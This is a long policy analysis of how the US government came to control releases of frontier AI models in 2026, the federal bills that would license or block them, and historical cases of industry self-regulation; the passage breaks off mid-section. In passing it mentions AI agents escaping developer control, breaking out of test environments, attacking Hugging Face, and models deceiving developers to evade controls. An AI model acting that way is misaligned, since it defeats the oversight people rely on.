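Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided for themselves who could use their strongest cybersecurity models early, Anthropic through a programme called Project Glasswing and OpenAI through one called Daybreak. On July 17, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was taking over the decision. One person said future partner lists would need explicit government approval.

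That would go beyond the June order, which lets developers "collaborate" with officials to select partners. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle, and CNBC's source said it would give the White House control over which companies could use new models. These claims come from anonymous sources, and a White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

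Choosing a model's first customers differs from licensing its release, since the developer might still sell it to everyone a month later. But early access is valuable. A bank that can use a new model to search its own software for flaws before criminals have one is safer, and it may also get ahead of its competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership in the trusted partner programme "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Whoever draws up the list can use it to reward friends, which is a problem even if every model eventually reaches the public.

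### The framework stays secret

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and showed it to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms at a meeting on August 4. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish the framework, and only companies in the process would see the details. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

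Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to do badly on it. That justifies hiding the test questions, but not how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal. The Atlantic Council wants the government to publish that kind of rule, including which capabilities trigger a review and how much notice a company gets before an order takes effect.

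A left-right coalition asked the White House to publish the framework, but as of September it had not. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. This supports the critics' worry about regulatory capture, though unexpectedly without a licensing law. Established firms have an advantage because they know rules that their rivals have never seen.

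The testers' independence is also in doubt. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) were informally reporting to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The centre has no authority to restrict models, but its findings can influence officials who do. If those officials also direct the testers, developers will find it harder to tell technical objections from political ones.

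### Conner's argument and the White House's reply

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this a de facto licensing system. In his Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), he asks which models the secret framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

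He had set out the full case in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. In his view, these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. He says the system works without a statute because the Fable shutdown implicitly threatened every other developer.

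Conner's main concern is abuse. A president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, delay a company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own, or secretly demand that a model give certain political answers. None of this is known to have happened. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Some bills now before Congress attempt this.

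People with different politics reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and argued that even the administration did not seem to know what a developer had to do to pass. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published in the newsletter Transformer, called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted arbitrarily and only after release.

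The White House rejects the description. After reports of a green light for GPT-5.6, an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official pointed to the June order and said all testing was voluntary.

The official's statement is correct about the law before a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also concludes that the order stops short of formal licensing. The legal website Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have imposed licensing anyway, because it invokes no statute that would allow it. But Conner's claim is about what developers do, and OpenAI says it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request and later got a green light. The official's statement also fits badly with the Fable order,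 which left Anthropic no choice about foreign users.

### Could a developer say no?

| Model | What the government did | Known effect on availability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign users, after release | Offline for 19 days |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | The same | Offline for about two weeks, then limited to approved American organisations |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release | Public launch 13 days later than planned |
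| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | No reported delay |
| OpenAI's Astra | Reviewed it before release | No reported delay from the review, though OpenAI had slowed the model under its own framework |

The government has therefore delayed models but is not known to have refused one permanently. Mythos 5 is the closest case to a permanent refusal, but Anthropic had restricted that model from the start.

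No developer is known to have declined a review and then released a covered model. The closest case is Anthropic's. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration turned to export controls only after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate had failed. But the dispute was about a flaw in a model that customers were already using, the voluntary framework did not exist yet, and Anthropic already had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department. So the administration was not punishing Anthropic for declining a review, though it did show what might happen to a company that officials consider uncooperative.

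OpenAI accepted limits on its own model two weeks later. Conner infers that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's treatment. This is plausible, but a source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before the Fable shutdown. OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason to cooperate, since it would need officials' goodwill for its next model.

The government's weak legal position might not protect a developer much. Commerce can act in an afternoon, while a lawsuit usually takes months, and a leading model loses much of its value once rivals catch up. So a company could win its case and still have been better off cooperating. The government can also pressure developers in other ways. In March, for example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

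Developers also face less dramatic pressure to wait for a review. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised them to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Once a company builds the review into its schedule, waiting disrupts little, and releasing a model without a review starts to look reckless to its lawyers and customers. This could make de facto licensing permanent without another shutdown.

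OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26 without an answer from the government. But it waited, and it probably would not have launched against the administration's wishes while Fable 5 was still offline. GPT-5.6 was therefore at level 5 in practice for 13 days. On the available evidence, Google's model was not at level 5, because Google shared it in advance but isn't known to have waited for consent. Conner is right about the early summer, but "system" is a strong word for a practice with so few known cases.

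The reviews also miss Chinese models. The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary process leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, and Chinese developers have little reason to join. On July 17, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks called this "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," arguing that the rest of the world would not follow American rules if Americans slowed themselves down.

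Sacks's argument gets stronger as the gap between American and foreign models narrows. A two-week review uses up little of a one-year lead but much of a lead of a few weeks. With the shorter lead, attackers may also soon have a comparable model that no American official has tested. A short delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their software, as Sacks himself wanted.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

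On September 29, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The accord's commitments are voluntary, and there are no penalties for breaking them. It covers how companies oversee themselves and doesn't require them to wait for consent before a release. On December 3, the White House announced the first deadlines, which Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls, meaning a company's own checks on its conduct, are due by January 31, 2027.

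The auditors will therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are due. The accord is faster than the Illinois law, which will not require audits until 2028, but the law protects the auditor's independence and lets the state fine a company that breaks the rules. If the standards due in January are general, each company will mostly be checking itself against its own idea of safety, as it does under its framework.

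Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, thinks this is the accord's main fault. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, published by Brookings, objects that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler sees too little control over the companies and Conner sees too much, but both could be right if the administration is too lenient in the accord and too arbitrary in the reviews. The accord deals with a company's internal safety work, while the reviews affect when a powerful model reaches the public.

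### Frameworks or fear of cyberattacks?

The events of 2026 mostly didn't follow the path critics predict, in which licensing grows out of the companies' safety frameworks. The June order doesn't mention those frameworks, and its threshold comes from a classified NSA test that covers only cyber capability. The order gave the main work to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency, and a supporting role to the Commerce Department. When Commerce acted against Anthropic, it relied on export law.

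GPT-5.6 provides the best evidence that the government was using its own standard. In OpenAI's tests, the model did not reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's framework. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks for an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore planned to release it to everyone, but the government asked for limits.

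Other voluntary practices had more influence. Anthropic gave Mythos to a handful of chosen partners in April, the June order included a similar stage, and by July officials reportedly wanted to approve the partners themselves. This resembles the process critics describe, with a company's precaution coming under government control within about three months. Limiting access is one of the frameworks' safeguards, so they may have made the idea more familiar. But even without a framework, Anthropic could have thought of sharing a hacking tool with defenders first.

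Voluntary testing also gave officials experience. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's testers see major new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Without these agreements, CAISI would probably have been less able to test GPT-5.6 in two weeks. That would likely have meant a longer delay or a less informed decision, since the administration was already worried about any model as capable as Mythos.

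## Would the federal bills of 2026 create a licence?

One of the bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a licence by requiring developers to get approval before they release an advanced AI model. The other main bills let the developer decide whether to release a model unless the government objects, although the wording of two of them leaves some doubt about this. None of the bills is law, and those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

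*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Schiff's bill with two from the House. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July, and one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, revised it in November. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

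Two more bills come from the Senate. Mark Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board with access to new models 45 days before their release. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licences for AI in 2023, have since sponsored a bill for an evaluation programme run by the Energy Department.

### When the government does not answer

Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1, gives the government all the required information the same day, and never hears back. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could release the model at once. Under Warner's bill, it could release the model on April 15, after the board's 45 days, and under MONITOR it could not release the model at all.

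The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is harder to classify. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, it would prohibit a developer from deploying a covered system unless the developer complies with the programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The ban depends on whether the developer has met its obligations, not on the model's test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model with alarming results. But if complying includes waiting for the Energy Department to finish its evaluation, a slow department could delay every model, and the bill would work like a licence.

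Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the Commerce Secretary could then block a release. If a developer had to wait for the tests to finish, however long they took, it would need the government's cooperation for every model.

| Bill | Latest step | Who decides on a release | If the government never answers | Level on the scale |
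|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 3, 2026 | The new Commerce regulator | The model stays unreleased | 5 |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of December 2, 2026 | The developer, within government standards, unless the Commerce Secretary blocks it | The developer may release it, unless it must wait for the tests to end | 3 and 4, possibly 5 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925 | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | The developer may release it | 2 and 4 |
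| FRONTIER Act, November version | Revised by Trahan, without her Republican partner | The developer, unless the government blocks it | The developer may release it | 2 and 4 |
| AI Safety Board bill | Blocked by an objection in the Senate | The developer, after giving the board access | The developer may release it after 45 days | 1, with a waiting period |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Proposed in 2025 | The developer, once it has complied with the programme | The developer may release it, unless it must wait for the evaluation to end | 1, possibly 5 |

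How much a bill would slow developers down depends on more than its level. The standard a model must meet and the way a developer can appeal also matter a great deal, and Hashim and colleagues describe neither for MONITOR. A licence with a narrow standard, a short deadline and a quick appeal might hold up fewer models than a vaguely worded power to block. A clause that treated a model as approved after 60 days without an answer would move MONITOR down to level 4, because the developer could go ahead without one.

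### What the FRONTIER Act takes from the frameworks

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan wrote with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, adopts the companies' frameworks more directly than the other bills do. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, wording that the three state laws also use. The developer identifies its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, and reviews the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. An outside auditor checks every year whether the developer has followed its framework.

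The bill also reuses the states' computing-power threshold and their casualty and damage figures for a catastrophe. A practice that companies began in 2023 thus reached Congress through California. This supports the critics' claim that legislators copy the frameworks.

The bills also fill gaps in the texts they copy. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if somebody gets hurt. The July bill covers any loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that the bill also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, which a June draft had left out.

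The bill's heavier duties depend on a developer's AI spending as well as its revenue, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

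The rules for what a framework must contain give the strongest support to the critics' fear of gradual tightening. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements and would have to review them every year, so the Under Secretary could make the frameworks stricter without another vote in Congress. Officials could not widen the bill's coverage in the same way. They could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so over time the law might impose stricter requirements on fewer companies.

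### Licences for the inspectors

The FRONTIER Act would create a licence, but for the organisations that inspect AI developers. Each very large developer would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That is a much more demanding question than the one an Illinois auditor must answer, which is mainly whether the company followed the law and its own plan. But an unfavorable assessment would not stop a release. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who would then decide whether to act.

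The assessors would have strong reasons to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. A cautious assessor might protect itself by recommending a fix for every conceivable problem, and the government would struggle to tell the serious warnings from the defensive ones. The firm a16z made a similar objection to the perjury penalty in SB 1047.

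The June draft already included these organisations, and NetChoice, which represents technology companies, warned that the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The maximum penalty rose from $1 million per violation in that draft to $1 million per violation per day by July.

### An order that expires

The strongest power in the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.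 The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington, D.C.

These deadlines make the power quite different from a licence, because an existing restriction ends if the Secretary does nothing.

The power is still strong while an order lasts. A developer that defied one could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for a single violation lasting all 90 days, and a wilful violation would be a crime. An administration could renew an order repeatedly, though it would have to defend each new finding.

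One clause would take power away from the government by making these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would find it harder to repeat the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, for which the Commerce Department used export controls. They might still try by giving a different reason, such as stopping foreign companies from copying the model. But a developer would have a much better argument in court than Anthropic had in June, and less reason to wait for informal permission.

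A legal power with firm limits can replace a looser one, so a bill that grew out of the companies' frameworks could leave developers further from licensing than they were in the summer of 2026, when no such law existed. The critics don't allow for this when they treat a new legal power as a step towards a licence.

Trahan's November version keeps a power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills they compare, because it has no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan has said the two are still talking.

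### Government standards in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are much less willing to rely on developers' own plans. When they released an outline on November 19, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments. She wanted a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

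The draft bill would still require safety frameworks. But models would also have to meet government standards, and federal evaluators working inside the companies would do the testing. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The sponsors promise due process, which presumably means some way to contest a decision.

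The framework is a small part of the SAFE AI Act's design. The developer would still write one but would no longer have the final say on which risks are acceptable. Officials' judgement would come first, whereas under the FRONTIER Act they would mostly supervise the developer's judgement and overrule it in an emergency.

The draft would also regulate development more closely than the other bills. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve, or on development inputs such as computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, a separate House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track such research and let it request companies' figures, including estimates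 of work done without human review.

A limit on the pace of development could burden a company more than a requirement to get a licence before release. A developer waiting for a release licence loses some weeks of sales but can keep training its next model. Under a pace limit, it has to slow its research once it reaches its permitted rate of growth, even if officials have approved everything it wants to sell.

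The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the main rules would begin around the end of 2028.

### Where Schiff's licence came from

In September, Schiff wrote that he was glad "the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He especially liked the idea of independent monitors inside the companies, and wanted a law requiring them at every developer. Critics of the frameworks could cite this as a clear example of a senator treating the companies' interest in oversight as a reason to legislate.

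But monitors are not a licence, and Schiff gave other reasons for acting. He cited AI agents that had escaped their developers' control, and Congress's failure to regulate social media. Hashim and colleagues say his licensing scheme would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If they are right, the nearest model for the approval requirement is the government's own summer reviews, which drew little from the frameworks. The companies' support for regulation may have made Schiff's bill easier to propose without supplying the approval requirement, its most important clause.

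### Why the Senate talks stalled

The September negotiations were the most promising because they included the people who control the Senate's agenda. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They did not publish a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks.

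The draft would have given developers a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked certain unsafe models, and a company could have challenged the decision in federal court. This puts the draft at level 3 on the scale from promise to permission, with one power at level 4. SB 1047 had the same combination, which worried developers more than either rule would have alone. Cruz had invited Altman to condemn government approval of AI in 2025, but was now discussing a power to stop a model's release.

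On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later they were disagreeing about how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). They had not settled how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models.

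The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A markup is the session where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, and the lame duck is the period between the November election and the new Congress. In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, none of which came from these talks.

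Whether a blocking power works depends largely on who tests the models and when. If developers choose and pay the testers, officials may learn about a dangerous model too late to stop it. If the government runs the tests before each release, developers may end up waiting for the results, and the power to block starts to resemble a licence. Senators who agree on a blocking power can therefore still disagree about how much control the government would have in practice.

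Warner tried to pass his own bill in the Senate at about the same time, but it needed every senator's consent and Cruz objected. One objection is little evidence of how many senators oppose the idea. Warner promised to keep pushing, Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). His bill would replace the administration's voluntary 30 days of early access with a mandatory 45 days, but access alone would not let anyone refuse a release. Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

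### The price of preemption

Much of the bargaining since 2025 has been over preemption, where federal law overrides state law. AI companies and many Republicans want a single national rule to replace the state laws. Supporters of regulation want a federal safety law, and many would accept some preemption if that law were strong enough.

Republicans first tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the summer of 2025, without offering federal safety rules in return. The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the plan to make compliance a condition of receiving money from a federal broadband programme, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The change was meant to satisfy a rule that keeps measures unrelated to the budget out of certain budget bills. Amodei called the moratorium "too blunt" and asked Congress to require developers to disclose their testing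 methods and safety plans, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have set federal rules and overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

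The sponsors responded by turning the safety part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. They also narrowed the preemption clause. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, the subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. It preserved laws that apply to every business, so California could still have sued OpenAI for unfair competition. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

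This kind of preemption would obviously appeal to opponents of licensing, because it would stop states from making their framework laws a little stricter each year. But the July clause listed only transparency, audits and incident reports, so it might not have covered the state law that matters most to them, one requiring approval before release. A court might still have struck down such a law for conflicting with the federal scheme, but the clause would have displaced mild state rules more clearly than an approval requirement.

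Anthropic's leaked draft bill offered a different trade in October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic had asked for a blocking power in June, but officials could seldom have used the one in this draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

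None of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. Jacobs described hers as "a floor – not a ceiling". Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Leaving those laws in place makes the bills more attractive to safety advocates and state officials, but it denies companies and Republicans the main thing they hoped to get. A developer that has to obey California's law anyway has less reason to support an additional federal law.

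### The next Congress

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Their committee chairs will decide which bills get hearings and votes, so a licensing bill like Schiff's has a better chance of serious consideration than it did under Cruz. Broad preemption has become less likely. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had published her own plan for catastrophic AI risks in October.

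Passing a licensing law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support. President Trump can also veto a bill, and his June executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Democrats may also have doubts, because Trump's Commerce Department would control a licence that took effect before 2029. The same officials who restricted Anthropic's models in June would decide which new models the public could use. Anyone who shares Conner's fear of political favouritism has a reason to prefer short emergency orders that can be appealed to a judge over a general power to approve models.

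A blocking power therefore looks more likely than a licence. Schiff, Trahan and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors all want a blocking power. Cruz was negotiating over one, as were the sponsors of a July House bill, described in Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026), that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Such a power goes well beyond the emerging consensus that CSIS, a Washington think tank, described in *Toward a Federal Framework*, which was that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

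The remaining disagreements are about the standard for blocking a model, who tests it, and whether the developer has to wait for the tests. A waiting requirement could decide whether a bill creates a licence, and negotiators could easily change it late in the process by adding or deleting a deadline.

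## Do voluntary codes bring regulation closer or hold it off?

On September 15, 2026, two Republicans in Congress differed on where the AI industry's own rules should lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-regulate" and don't need the government to slow them down. Senator Thom Tillis wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, and then, he said, "We could codify some of them" (both quoted in Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

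Tillis described what critics of the frameworks fear, that a voluntary code will become a draft of the law. Johnson described what many safety advocates feared in 2023, that a code would take the law's place. The same code can do both, by delaying a law for years and then shaping its text.

### Self-regulation as deterrence

The best-known economic model of the question, in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), supports the safety advocates' prediction. In the model, companies restrain themselves so that the public won't push for a law. Pushing for a law takes effort and money, because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. Companies can therefore avoid the law by giving the public enough of what it wants that the rest isn't worth lobbying for.

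Suppose a strict pollution law would be worth $100 million to the public, and a campaign costing $40 million is certain to win it. If the companies do nothing, the public campaigns and ends up $60 million better off. If the companies first make voluntary cuts worth $65 million to the public, the law would add only $35 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so nobody campaigns. The companies escape the remaining cuts, and the public is $5 million better off than if it had campaigned.

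By the same arithmetic, voluntary cuts worth $65 million no longer deter a campaign if its cost falls to $20 million, because the law would still add $35 million. A well-publicised accident can lower the cost very quickly by giving people a common cause and making politicians more willing to listen to them. It may also convince people that the law is worth more than they had thought.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on companies' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases where the threat increased. This is good evidence that companies respond to the threat, but it doesn't show that the reductions prevented any laws. Conservation groups also put pressure on companies directly, which could produce the same pattern.

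*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Most large American AI developers now have a safety framework, so by this measure the industry is well placed to discourage legislation. But probably few voters have heard of the frameworks, and an experiment can't easily reproduce what people think after a company has abandoned a promise.

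In a later model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation* finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A few years' delay matters a lot in AI, because models that nobody had tested when a debate began may be obsolete by the time it ends.

A law that follows a voluntary code is also weak evidence that the code led to it, because public distrust may have caused both. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that the codes appeared in industries that the public and the government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. Legislators are likely to regulate those industries anyway. It is more useful to know whether officials had already decided to legislate when the code appeared, and whose rules they used in the law.

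### Recombinant DNA

People who want scientists to regulate themselves often point to the early years of genetic engineering. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), she dropped the experiment after a colleague warned that the bacterium might spread cancer. Researchers later suspended some kinds of work on recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules.

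The Asilomar agreements on recombinant DNA research were followed by federal rules, though Congress never passed a law on the subject. *Pathogen Security* is therefore partly right in drawing the usual lesson, that "by being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation." Donald Fredrickson, who then directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the work, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by 1976 the agreements were losing their hold on scientists and local opponents were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. On June 23, 1976, the NIH issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required its approval before researchers changed a project already under way.

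For scientists with NIH money, the agency's guidelines on recombinant DNA research came close to licensing. They were issued 16 months after Asilomar and needed no new statute, because the NIH could attach conditions to its grants.

The guidelines did not cover private companies, and Congress tried to close that gap. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 bills between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978, some of which would have required researchers to get a licence. They think the guidelines probably drew Congress's attention, partly because several legislators found them inadequate. None of the bills became law, but Maryland, New York and several towns adopted their own rules.

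The bills failed for several reasons, and self-regulation was probably not the main one. Leading researchers concluded in 1977 that they had greatly overstated the danger. That June, 137 people at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. The House and Senate also disagreed about whether to override stricter local rules. The House bill would have done so, while Kennedy wanted to preserve them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Spivak and colleagues write that the benefits had become obvious by 1978, when scientists used the technique to make human insulin.

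Congress had a text to work from when it failed to pass a recombinant DNA law. Burke Zimmerman wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for a House health subcommittee, that nobody had ever disagreed that the safety standards would be the NIH guidelines. The arguments were about procedure, preemption and enforcement. His own proposal, which also failed, would have applied the guidelines to everyone for two years, with fines of $5,000 and court injunctions. So the guidelines almost completely determined what a law would have contained, but agreement on them was not enough to pass one.

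The recombinant DNA case resembles AI in some ways. Scientists raised the alarm about their own work, states acted before Congress did, and commercial competition put pressure on the rules. Yi notes that a university team broke them in the race to clone the insulin gene. But the American government does not pay for most frontier AI research, so it can't use grants to impose an approval requirement. Another difference is that recombinant DNA looked safer each year, and the revised guidelines of January 1979 exempted many experiments, while AI models became better at breaking into computers.

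### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's code looks more like an AI company's safety framework. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made all its members adopt it.

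The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which procedures a company should have but not how much pollution it could release. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

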